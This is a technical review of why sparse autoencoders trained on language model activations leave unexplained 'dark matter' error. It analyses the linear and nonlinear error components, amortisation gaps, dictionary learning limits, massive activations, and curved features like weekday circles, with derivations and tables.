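Engels and colleagues test whether a vector is a sparse sum of feature directions by reusing the regression that predicted the size of the error, with the vector's squared length as the new target. The vector passes the test if the regression's score is high.

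The prediction is exact in the simple case from earlier, where the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. When strengths vary, the squared length of $x = \sum_i f_i y_i$ is $\sum_i f_i^2$, whereas a linear function can only produce a weighted sum, $\sum_i b_i f_i$.

If the values $f_i$ are never negative, the best weight that gets the average right is

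$$b_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i]}$$

and the prediction is only approximate. Engels and colleagues work out the case in which each $f_i$ follows a Poisson distribution, which produces whole numbers such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a rate of 1 the weight is 2, so the linear function predicts 0, 2, 4 and 6 where the true squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9. They report a correlation of 0.73 between prediction and truth, but this is an arithmetic slip. Their own formula gives

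$$\rho = \frac{6}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.90$$

which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.82. For any other rate $\lambda$, the same algebra gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2\lambda}{4\lambda^2 + 6\lambda + 1}$$

which is never below 0.8.

Real feature directions overlap, so the researchers also tried the test on vectors whose composition they knew. They took the output of an SAE with 131,000 latents, removed its fixed offset, and fitted a linear function to predict its squared length. The fitted weight on each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activation, roughly as the derivation predicts.

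However, passing the test does not show that features are sparse or that they combine additively. The derivation does not assume sparsity, so an on-off feature that is present on half of all tokens fits as well as a rare one. A non-additive code can also pass. In the earlier example $x = (f_1, f_2, f_1 f_2)$, with both features 0 or 1, every entry equals its own square. The squared length is therefore the sum of the entries, which a linear function predicts perfectly.

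A vector with no features in it at all can pass as well. Take a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction and total variance $V$, whose centre lies at a distance $c$ from the origin. Points on the far side of the cloud are longer than points on the near side, and a linear function can pick this up. The score works out to

$$R^2 = \frac{2c^2}{2c^2 + V}$$

and it exceeds 0.9 if $c^2$ is five times $V$.

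Linear prediction fails for some perfectly linear features. If a feature is −1 and 1 equally often and otherwise 0, no linear function of it can predict its square, because the square is the same for both signs. The antipodal pairs among dense latents suggest that language models have features with both positive and negative values.

Engels and colleagues ran the test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using all the Gemma Scope SAEs for that layer. They could predict the activation's squared length almost perfectly, which they called reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. This is weak support, because many other vectors would also pass the test. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable, and they took this as a sign that the error is not mostly a sparse sum of the network's features.

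Part of that difference follows from their definition of nonlinear error. Subtracting the best linear prediction removes any absent feature that a linear map can read off the activation, and those features would have raised the score. Introduced error also might not score low. If each active latent added a misfit of roughly constant size, and these misfits were roughly perpendicular, their squared sizes would add up across active latents, and a linear function might predict the total fairly well.

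### Checking the estimates on synthetic activations

The three terms are unknown for a real activation, so Engels and colleagues built a case in which they could control them. They took an SAE from layer 20 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 68, and used its output in place of the activations. This output is a sparse sum of known directions, and presumably resembles the sum of true features. They then passed it through the SAE again. They simulated absent features by masking some of the latents, the dense component by adding Gaussian noise to the stand-in activation, and the introduced error by adding Gaussian noise to the new reconstruction.

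They estimated both components from the error curves, as above, and compared the estimates with the amounts of noise they had added:

| Where they added noise | Correlation with the estimated dense component | Correlation with the estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate mostly follows the right kind of noise. The researchers point out that the 0.14 means a little of the dense component may leak into the nonlinear error, which is also what the noise calculation above would lead us to expect.

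The check shows that the method works when the model's assumptions about the terms hold. Independent noise in the reconstruction is unpredictable by design, but a real SAE's errors depend on the activation. The stand-in activations also contain only directions that an SAE has learned, and none of the simulated dense components was a nonlinear feature.

A second experiment gave worse results. The researchers generated vectors with 4,000 entries, each the sum of about 100 random directions drawn from a pool of 100,000 whose frequencies followed a power law. They simulated the reconstruction by leaving some directions out of the sum. Even with no noise, the reconstruction and the linear prediction of the error together did not account for all the variance. As the researchers left out more directions, the amount explained followed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, instead of the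 straight line from the first experiment.

The parabola has a simple explanation. Let $q$ be the share of the variance that belongs to the omitted directions. Because the directions are random, omitted and retained ones are spread over the same dimensions, and the best a linear map can do is to guess that a share $q$ of every deviation from the mean is missing. This leaves

$$q(1-q)$$

of the variance unexplained. The amount is zero when nothing or everything is missing, and reaches 25% when half the variance is. By the definition in use, all of it is nonlinear error, yet the features are ordinary directions, their sum is exact, and the simulated SAE makes no mistakes on the features it has.

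Engels and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, since earlier work on GPT-2 had also found that random vectors behave differently from real activations. The formula partly supports their view. At 16,384 latents, the fitted curves give a total FVU of 0.311, at which random directions would leave 21% of the variance as nonlinear error, well above the fitted 12%. The features missing from Gemma's SAEs therefore seem to overlap with the learned ones less than random directions would. But some overlap is likely, and any overlap means that the nonlinear error includes more than introduced error.

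### Comparing the two parts

If the linear error contains many features that the original SAE lacks and the nonlinear error does not, a new SAE should reconstruct the linear error more easily. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its linear and nonlinear errors are about equally large. They trained one new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens, until training converged. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error.

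The gap is in the expected direction. It may even understate the difference, because the linear error should also contain the dense component, which an SAE would find hard to learn. Other considerations favour the linear error from the start. It is a linear function of the activation, and a linear map turns one sparse sum into another:

$$B\sum_i f_i\, y_i = \sum_i f_i\, (B y_i)$$

If the activation is a sparse sum, the linear error is one too, whether or not the original SAE missed the features in it. An SAE may also do better on the linear error simply because that error's variance lies in fewer directions.

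An SAE may be able to learn the introduced error as well. That error involves only the features and latents active on a token, so it too is a sum of a few vectors. If the original SAE often overestimates or underestimates a feature, it leaves an error along that feature's direction, which a new SAE can learn. This may be why the second SAE could still explain 41% of the nonlinear error. The introduced-error hypothesis therefore does not clearly predict which of the two new SAEs should do better.

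To get around the dense component, the researchers also compared how interpretable the new latents were. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read the texts that most activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. The researchers tested 1,000 random latents from each SAE, using 50 texts where the latent was inactive and 70 where it was active, with the active texts spread evenly from weak to strong activation. The SAE trained on nonlinear error scored about five percentage points lower, and the gap was similar at every strength of activation.

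The nonlinear error also helps to predict the size of a wider SAE's error on the same token. When the researchers added the nonlinear error's squared length to the regression that predicts one SAE's error from another's, the unexplained variance fell by up to 5%. This fits the idea that making an SAE wider does not reduce the nonlinear error. It is only weak evidence about what the nonlinear error consists of, since any component that stayed constant while the rest shrank would improve the prediction.

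### What a five-point gap can support

The difference in FVU is probably not due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran a standard set of SAE evaluations five times with different random seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE. The noise varied widely between metrics, and no other metric came close to squared reconstruction error for stability and telling SAEs apart.

Automated interpretability is noisier. Shi and colleagues, summarising the audit, give it a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, against 5.4 to 6.6 for the most reliable of the probing metrics. By the audit's rule, two single scores differ reliably only if the gap is at least about 3.9 times the standard deviation between reruns, so a five-point gap would need a standard deviation below about 1.3 points. Averaging over 1,000 latents should help to bring the standard deviation below that limit, but it does not help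 with variation between SAEs trained from different seeds, because only one SAE was trained on each part of the error.

The size of a gap matters even when the gap is reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This left 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so the directions were not entirely random, but the SAEs had much less freedom to learn than usual. One constrained SAE explained 79% of the variance in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85% for its unconstrained counterpart. Another scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for its counterpart.

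These comparisons make it risky to conclude much from a gap of five points, because two SAEs with similar scores can differ greatly in what they have learned. A higher score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, since SAEs with nearly random directions also score well. In a synthetic test with 3,200 known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. The SAE that explained 46% of the linear error may likewise have found few of the features missing from the original SAE.

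It is reasonable to think that the linear and nonlinear errors differ in composition, and that the linear error has more structure that can be learned and described. But these results do not justify calling the two "fundamentally different", a possibility that Engels and colleagues raise in their abstract. Both are hard to reconstruct, and an SAE trained on either finds latents that a language model can partly explain. We also do not know how large the gaps between them would be in a network with only linear features, where the same subtraction would still move the readable features into the linear error.

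The comparisons are even weaker at separating introduced error from nonlinear features. If some nonlinear features shared dimensions with learned ones and so leaked into the nonlinear error, a new SAE would probably struggle to rebuild them as sums of directions, and its latents would probably be harder to explain. The researchers attribute these same results to error introduced by the original SAE. They concede that their tests are approximate. They argue that introduced error exists separately from the dense component, but leave the size of each uncertain.

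### Predicting the error from earlier components

The activations in these experiments come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of the model adds the outputs of its two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for each sublayer, and Engels and colleagues used the reconstructions from these SAEs to predict the error of the SAE at layer 20. Depending on the sublayer, a linear map predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and up to about 10% of the total error.

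This success is modest, but no linear function of the layer-20 activation could have achieved it, because the nonlinear error is what remains after subtracting the best linear prediction from that activation. The additional information could have come from two places. First, the regression uses the sublayers' outputs separately, whereas the activation contains only their sum. Second, the earlier SAEs have their own thresholds and may keep or drop the same features as the layer-20 SAE, in which case their outputs would carry information about its mistakes.

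If shared thresholds are the reason, the result favours introduced error. If the separate outputs are the reason, some of the nonlinear error is structure that an SAE can represent earlier in the network but not after the model has added everything together. In either case, at least 86% of the nonlinear error remains unpredicted. A better encoder should remove many of the SAE's own mistakes, but it barely reduced the nonlinear error either, which is some evidence against the view that most of that error is introduced.

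## Can ordinary linear features produce the unpredicted error?

A better encoder barely reduced the nonlinear error in Gemma. Whether this is evidence that the error doesn't come from the SAE depends on what kinds of error an SAE itself introduces. We can study this mathematically or in simulation by using activations that are only sums of directions and examining the error an SAE leaves. Any nonlinear error in this case must come from the SAE.

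### Nonlinear error from linear features

As the algebra of the split showed, the nonlinear error is the amount by which the SAE's output differs from a linear function of the activation. For the Gemma SAEs this difference is modest. Their reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and so have roughly 81% of the squared length. A nonlinear error equal to 12.2% of the activations' variance is therefore about 15% of the variance of the SAE's output, and a single matrix could reproduce the other 85%.

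A small example shows that a missing direction is enough to cause nonlinear error. Suppose activations have two entries and the network has four features, with the directions $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Exactly one feature is active at a time, each equally often and with a strength of 1. The SAE has learned every direction except $(1,0)$. The best linear prediction of the error's first entry is $0.25 + 0.5\,x_1$, and the second entry is always zero:

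| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |

The activations have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so the FVU is 0.25. The error's variance around its own mean is 0.1875, and the regression predicts two thirds of that, leaving 0.0625. The nonlinear FVU is therefore 0.0625, even though every feature is a direction and the SAE makes no mistake on the features it has. The nonlinear error is as large on the three activations that the SAE reconstructs perfectly as on the one it misses, so its size on a given token need not reflect anything about that token.

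The nonlinear share of the squared error grows with the number of axes. If each of $n$ axes has two opposite features and the SAE still lacks one direction, this share is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2n}$, which is a quarter for two axes and close to half for many axes. The error has a nonlinear part because the two features on an axis are opposite signs of the same coordinate, and a linear map cannot reproduce one sign without the other.

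Learning the missing direction would remove this error completely, so the example does not explain why nonlinear FVU in Gemma's middle layers stays roughly constant as SAEs get wider. A limit on active latents comes closer. Let two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be present half the time, independently, and let the activation be $x = (2f_1, f_2)$. The SAE has both directions but can use only one latent per token. When both features are present it keeps the stronger one, and the error is

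$$e = (0,\; f_1 f_2)$$

The FVU is 0.2 and the nonlinear FVU is 0.05. The network only added the two features, but the error is their product, exactly as it would be if the network had stored an interaction between them. Raising the budget to two latents removes the error. Widening the SAE helps only if it learns a latent for the combination, which is easy with two features but not with thousands, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the width. This roughly matches what Engels and colleagues measured in Gemma's middle layers, where nonlinear FVU fell as L0 rose but not as width increased.

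Conversely, a feature that is not one-dimensional may produce no nonlinear error. If the days of the week form a circle in a plane that no other feature uses, and the SAE ignores that plane, a linear map can predict the error exactly from the activations, as it could for an ignored onion representation. If the SAE then learns one latent pointing towards Monday, with negative values set to zero, it reconstructs about a quarter of the plane's variance and leaves nonlinear error equal to about 2% of that variance. This error appears because the SAE now applies a nonlinear function to the circle, although the circle itself is unchanged.

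### Why an additive code can be hard to read

An SAE that has every feature's direction and a generous budget can still fail, because it has to work out each feature's value from an activation in which many features overlap. Garg and colleagues' bounds imply that a linear readout needs a dimension that grows roughly with the square of the number of active features $k$, while a nonlinear search needs one that grows only in proportion to $k$.

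The square comes from interference between active features. A linear reader for feature $i$ takes the dot product of the activation with some vector $b_i$. Every other active feature $j$, stored along $a_j$, adds $f_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$ to the result. If $k$ features are active and all their contributions have the same sign, keeping the total below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires each overlap $b_i \cdot a_j$ to be smaller than about $\varepsilon/k$. Overlaps between random directions in $n$ dimensions are around $1/\sqrt n$, so $n$ must be around $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

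Choosing the vectors more cleverly does not avoid this. Garg and colleagues allow $b_i$ to differ from $a_i$. Only the overlaps between one feature's reading vector and another's storage vector matter, so the storage vectors may be strongly correlated. But a low-rank matrix of overlaps with ones on its diagonal must have large entries off the diagonal, and this applies to every large subset of the features. It follows by a counting argument that some feature has at least $k$ others interfering with it whose contributions all have the same sign.

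In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. They calculate that a nonlinear search would need about 920 dimensions and a linear reader about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. The figures leave out the constants in the bounds, so they compare growth rates and aren't real requirements.

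The bound for linear readers describes a worst case, in which the reader has to succeed on every possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what happens with a typical combination instead. Contributions with random signs mostly cancel, so $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k/n}$ and not $k/\sqrt n$. For random feature directions and no noise, it is enough that

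$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features and about 3,060 for 20. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. So linear reading might work well on most tokens if a few dozen features are active and badly if hundreds are, and nobody knows the number. The guarantee also assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, which a trained network has no reason to respect.

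### The amortisation gap

An SAE's encoder applies a linear map followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder cannot perfectly recover all the feature values in one pass, even when a nonlinear search could. They assume that $M$ features share $n < M$ dimensions and that any two can occur together. They call the loss an amortisation gap, because the SAE learns one encoder for all inputs instead of solving for the best code on each one.

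1. Activate one feature alone. Its own latent must output its value, and every other latent must output zero. Those other latents may have negative readings before the ReLU.
2. Activate features $i$ and $j$ together. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so latent $i$ now reads the value of feature $i$ plus whatever feature $j$ contributes to that latent.
3. The result must still equal the value of feature $i$, so the contribution from $j$ must be exactly zero. The same goes for every pair.
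4. The table of readings, with one row per feature and one column per latent, therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and its rank is $M$. But every reading is a linear function of the same $n$ numbers, so the rank cannot exceed $n$. This is a contradiction, and no such encoder exists.

The failure occurs with three features whose directions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions. When only the first feature is active, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU removes the negative values, and the reconstruction is perfect. When the first two are active, each of their latents is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the SAE reconstructs half of the activation. If the three single features and the three pairs are equally common, the FVU is 0.125, and half of it, 0.0625, is nonlinear. This error arises even though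 the activations are sums of the features and the dictionary contains their exact directions. A search for the sparsest non-negative code for each activation would recover the correct values and leave no error.

The proof depends little on the ReLU. Its third step requires only that an active latent pass its reading on unchanged, which is also true in JumpReLU and TopK encoders. The theorem is limited because it concerns only perfect recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier results guaranteeing that an encoder close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes. The theorem also does not give the size of the gap, and it concerns the feature values, whereas reconstruction error is measured on the activation.

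Their experiments give some idea of the size. They generated vectors of 8 numbers from 16 features, three active at a time, and scored encoders by the average correlation between true and recovered feature values. When they gave each method the true dictionary, so that only the encoder could cause errors, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Optimising the code separately for each input, starting from the SAE encoder's output, scored highest. In a test that trained encoders on the true feature values, the gap between encoders was larger for 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. On real activations from GPT-2 small, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had about 10% less squared error than a standard one (0.055 against 0.061 after normalisation) while using slightly fewer latents per token. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, the types used in the dark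 matter measurements.

### How SAEs do on data that is linear by construction

If the encoder were the only problem, SAEs should still find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data suggest that they often do not. Each vector in the data has 100 entries and is the sum of about 20 active features from a pool of 3,200 random directions. The setup favored the SAEs, because their width of 3,200 and target L0 of 20 matched the data.

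When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, while the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When the features' frequencies varied widely, as they presumably do in language, all four types explained about 71%. The TopK SAE found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves fewer other decompositions for training to settle on.

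An FVU of 0.29 to 0.33 is therefore possible with no noise, no curved features and no interactions. This is close to the 0.311 that the fitted curve gives for Gemma's SAEs with 16,384 latents, but the match is a coincidence, and the synthetic vectors are much more crowded than Gemma's activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations that recovery starts to succeed at a dimension of about $2k\ln(M/k)$. That is about 203 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, twice as many as these vectors have. Even a perfect search might therefore fail to find the right feature values, though the TopK result shows that the directions can be learned.

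In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with more room for the features. It has 16,384 linear features, with about 34 active at a time, in 768 dimensions, though the same rule requires only 420 dimensions. The features are also correlated and arranged in hierarchies, so some can be active only when a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the feature is. The best SAE type scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

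The probe result shows that the worst-case bound can overstate the number of dimensions needed for typical data. With its constants dropped, the bound of Garg and colleagues requires about 2,000 dimensions for 34 active features out of 16,384, but linear probes detected the frequent features almost perfectly in 768 dimensions. Accurate linear readouts for those features therefore existed in this data, but SAE training did not find them.

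Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. This is true of their data by construction, because they built it from linear features. The result shows that an SAE can fail without nonlinear features, but it does not show that language models have none. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. This was deliberate, since real SAEs are presumably too narrow as well, but as a result some of the error came from features that had no latent and some from latents that blended several features.

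### Encoder or dictionary?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two possible causes. They generated activations from up to 10,000 linear features and recovered the feature values with FISTA, an algorithm that starts from an all-zero code for each input and improves it step by step. With the true dictionary, the recovered values had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values at every size in the main comparison. The activations therefore contained enough information for a nonlinear method to recover the feature values.

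Barin-Pacela and colleagues then replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA and kept the dictionaries. Recovery did not meaningfully improve, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. Many of the dictionary directions were wrong, and changing the feature values cannot correct them. The researchers conclude that learning the dictionary is the limiting factor.

This is compatible with the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, and David Klindt is an author of both papers. A better encoder helps when the dictionary is right, but trained SAEs have the wrong one. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. It did help sparse coding, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, a thousand examples raised the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, but with 10,000 features sparse coding also failed, with a correlation of about 0.3. Nobody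 yet has a method that learns good dictionaries at the scale of a language model, even for data known to be linear.

A better encoder can still help during training, because the dictionary then adapts to it. Vompa tested this with IHT-SAE, a TopK SAE that refines its latents over several iterations. Each iteration compares the reconstruction with the activation, adjusts all the latents to reduce the difference, and keeps the $k$ largest. On activations from the image model CLIP, 16 iterations raised the variance explained from 70% to 76%, which removed about a fifth of the error. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, did about as well.

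An SAE can lower its error without finding more of the network's features, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between their synthetic features by reducing the number of dimensions. As the overlap grew, most SAEs explained less of the variance, but matching-pursuit SAEs explained more while recovering the features less well, because their flexible encoders were fitting the overlaps. An encoder that reduces error on a real model may be doing the same, so we can't use the reduction to determine how much of the original error consisted of missed features.

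### Massive activations

On the language model Qwen3-4B, the variance explained was 99.9% with or without IHT-SAE's refinement, so there was little room for improvement. A dominant direction may explain the high score. Delisle and Tan found a direction that holds 99.9% of the variance in the middle of a related model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

Such a direction is about as linear as a feature can be, yet it can cause error in other directions. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs often reconstruct it by combining dozens of latents that each point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. In three of the models they examined, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents this way on tokens with massive activations, leaving about one for the rest of the activation. When they subtracted the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B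 and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models.

Massive activations appear to be a small confound in the measurements on Gemma and Llama. Delisle and Tan checked Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the same public collections that Engels and colleagues used, and found that the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2 to 5% higher than the reported figure. An FVU of 0.311 would rise to at most about 0.33, so massive activations do not explain the nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

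### Gradient pursuit on Gemma's SAEs

Engels and colleagues tested the encoder at that layer. They took the Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 60, froze their dictionaries, and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that builds a code for each activation separately. On every token, it had to use exactly as many latents as the original SAE. They repeated the regression on the new reconstructions. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same. Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit mainly corrects easy, linear errors such as shrinkage.

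If the 3 to 5% is a relative change, the total at 16,384 latents fell by only 0.009 to 0.016. Even if the whole drop were in the nonlinear error, nonlinear FVU would have fallen only from 0.122 to about 0.11. The small drop in the total is therefore the informative result, and it suggests that the original encoders were already choosing codes nearly as good as their dictionaries allowed at that L0. The amortisation gap in these SAEs, measured by reconstruction error, would then be small. A greedy search can miss the best code, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

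Linear features could still explain the result in several ways. Gradient pursuit uses the same latents and the same L0 as the original SAE, so it cannot recover features that have no latent or represent more features at once than that L0 allows. It also cannot correct latents whose directions are wrong. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, where every feature was linear, a better encoder on an SAE's dictionary made just as little difference. They measured how well feature values were recovered, not reconstruction error, so the comparison is imperfect. But a poor dictionary could explain the result on Gemma as well as nonlinear features could. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to improve the dictionary at a fixed L0 and see whether the nonlinear error falls, but for a real language model they have no true dictionary to test.

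## Do curved or interacting features end up in the error?

Another way to look for nonlinear features in the error is to take known features that don't fit the strong LRH and measure how much error an SAE makes on them. Some are curved, meaning their values lie along a curve rather than a line. Others may interact, so that two of them together produce a vector that differs from their sum.

### Circles of days and months

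Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described the best-known curved features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A location on a map is reducible if its latitude and longitude are independent, and a dog's breed is reducible because breeds are mutually exclusive. A full circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the values the other can take.

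The researchers argued that an SAE would cover a circle with many latents. Two directions span the circle's plane, but the SAE would need both for almost every point. The sparsity penalty is lower if it learns many directions around the circle and uses few at a time. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped latents by similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. The days of the week and the months appeared in circles in calendar order in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small.

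These circles were in the SAE's reconstructions, not in its error. It captured their overall shape, and the amount it missed depends on how finely its latents covered them.

### The error on a covered curve

Place $n$ latents at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let only the nearest one be active. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from its latent, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\theta$ and misses the point by $\sin\theta$. Averaging the squared miss over the circle gives

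$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is the activation multiplied by the FVU. The linear error is therefore the square of the FVU, and the rest is nonlinear:

| Latents on the circle | FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
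| 16 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

When an SAE covers a circle with latents, some nonlinear error remains, but doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it. If the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B consisted entirely of such circles, the SAE would have to use only four or five latents per circle to leave the 12% nonlinear error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted there.

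Allowing a second active latent removes the error completely, because every point between two neighbouring directions is a sum of positive multiples of them. This fits the finding that nonlinear FVU in Gemma's middle layers fell as L0, the average number of active latents, rose.

The error falls more slowly if the feature is a curved surface with more dimensions, but curvature alone does not set a permanent floor. On a surface of $D$ dimensions, the gaps between $n$ latents shrink as $n^{-1/D}$, so the squared error shrinks as $n^{-2/D}$. With $D = 7$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many latents. Even this decline would be visible in the Gemma SAEs at layer 20, which span a 64-fold range of widths. If the number of latents on a seven-dimensional surface grew in proportion to the width, the surface's error would fall by 70% over that range. For the error to fall by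 less than 10%, the surface would need about 79 dimensions.

Curves could still keep the nonlinear error constant if wider SAEs used few of their new latents to represent them. The error could also stay constant because two effects happen to cancel. An SAE's error on a circle it ignores is linear, so as SAEs grow, newly covered curves might add nonlinear error about as fast as finer coverage removes it from curves already covered. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

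### Where SAEs spend their latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried about the opposite problem, that SAEs spend too many latents on curves. ("Manifold" is the general term for a curve or curved surface.) In their model, feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and contributes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ if the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. Training divides $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

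$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

Suppose feature frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and each feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, refining common curves reduces the loss more than learning rare features does, and the number of features an SAE with $N$ latents learns grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, where one feature was curved and the rest were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

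Curved features could therefore increase the error indirectly, by using latents that would otherwise represent other features. But those other features would be ordinary directions, so most of the added error would probably be linear.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Toy SAEs used more than 10,000 latents on some high-dimensional spheres. When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, which the researchers consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. The loss includes the sparsity penalty, so the level at which it stops improving is not a floor on reconstruction error.

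They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire, which would make the harmful case plausible. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which is on the harmless side.

They also looked for densely covered curves at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the layers where nonlinear FVU stayed constant. Very few latents had a close neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined, each such latent's neighbour never fired. This is evidence only against dense coverage, because latents evenly spaced around a circle don't have neighbours that similar unless there are at least 26 of them. With seven latents, one for each day of the week, the similarity between neighbours would be only 0.62.

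In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on known curves. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how the model represented ages, temperatures, colours, years and other quantities. For each quantity, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained levelled off only after they had selected many more latents than the curve has dimensions. In most SAEs, some of the latents for years fired on every tenth year, and others carried information about the decade.

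This plateau describes how many latents of one trained SAE help represent a curve, not how error changes with width, so it is unrelated to the constant term in the scaling laws. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstructions must have preserved the curve's geometry, even if that geometry is spread across many latents. They object that the latents are hard to interpret individually, but they do not report that SAEs reconstruct curves worse than other features.

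They also cite a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues of how a model counts characters, as an example of a number that lies along an open curve rather than a loop. The calculation for the circle also holds approximately here. If neighbouring latents are $\delta$ radians apart and one is active at a time, the SAE misses about $\delta^2/12$ of the squared length, which is 1% for a gap of 20 degrees.

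### A ring or seven points?

The weekday circle needs many latents only if the model also uses the positions between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little sign that it does. When they moved a weekday token's activation steadily around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They show that the smooth changes found in earlier work occur when one intervenes close to the output.

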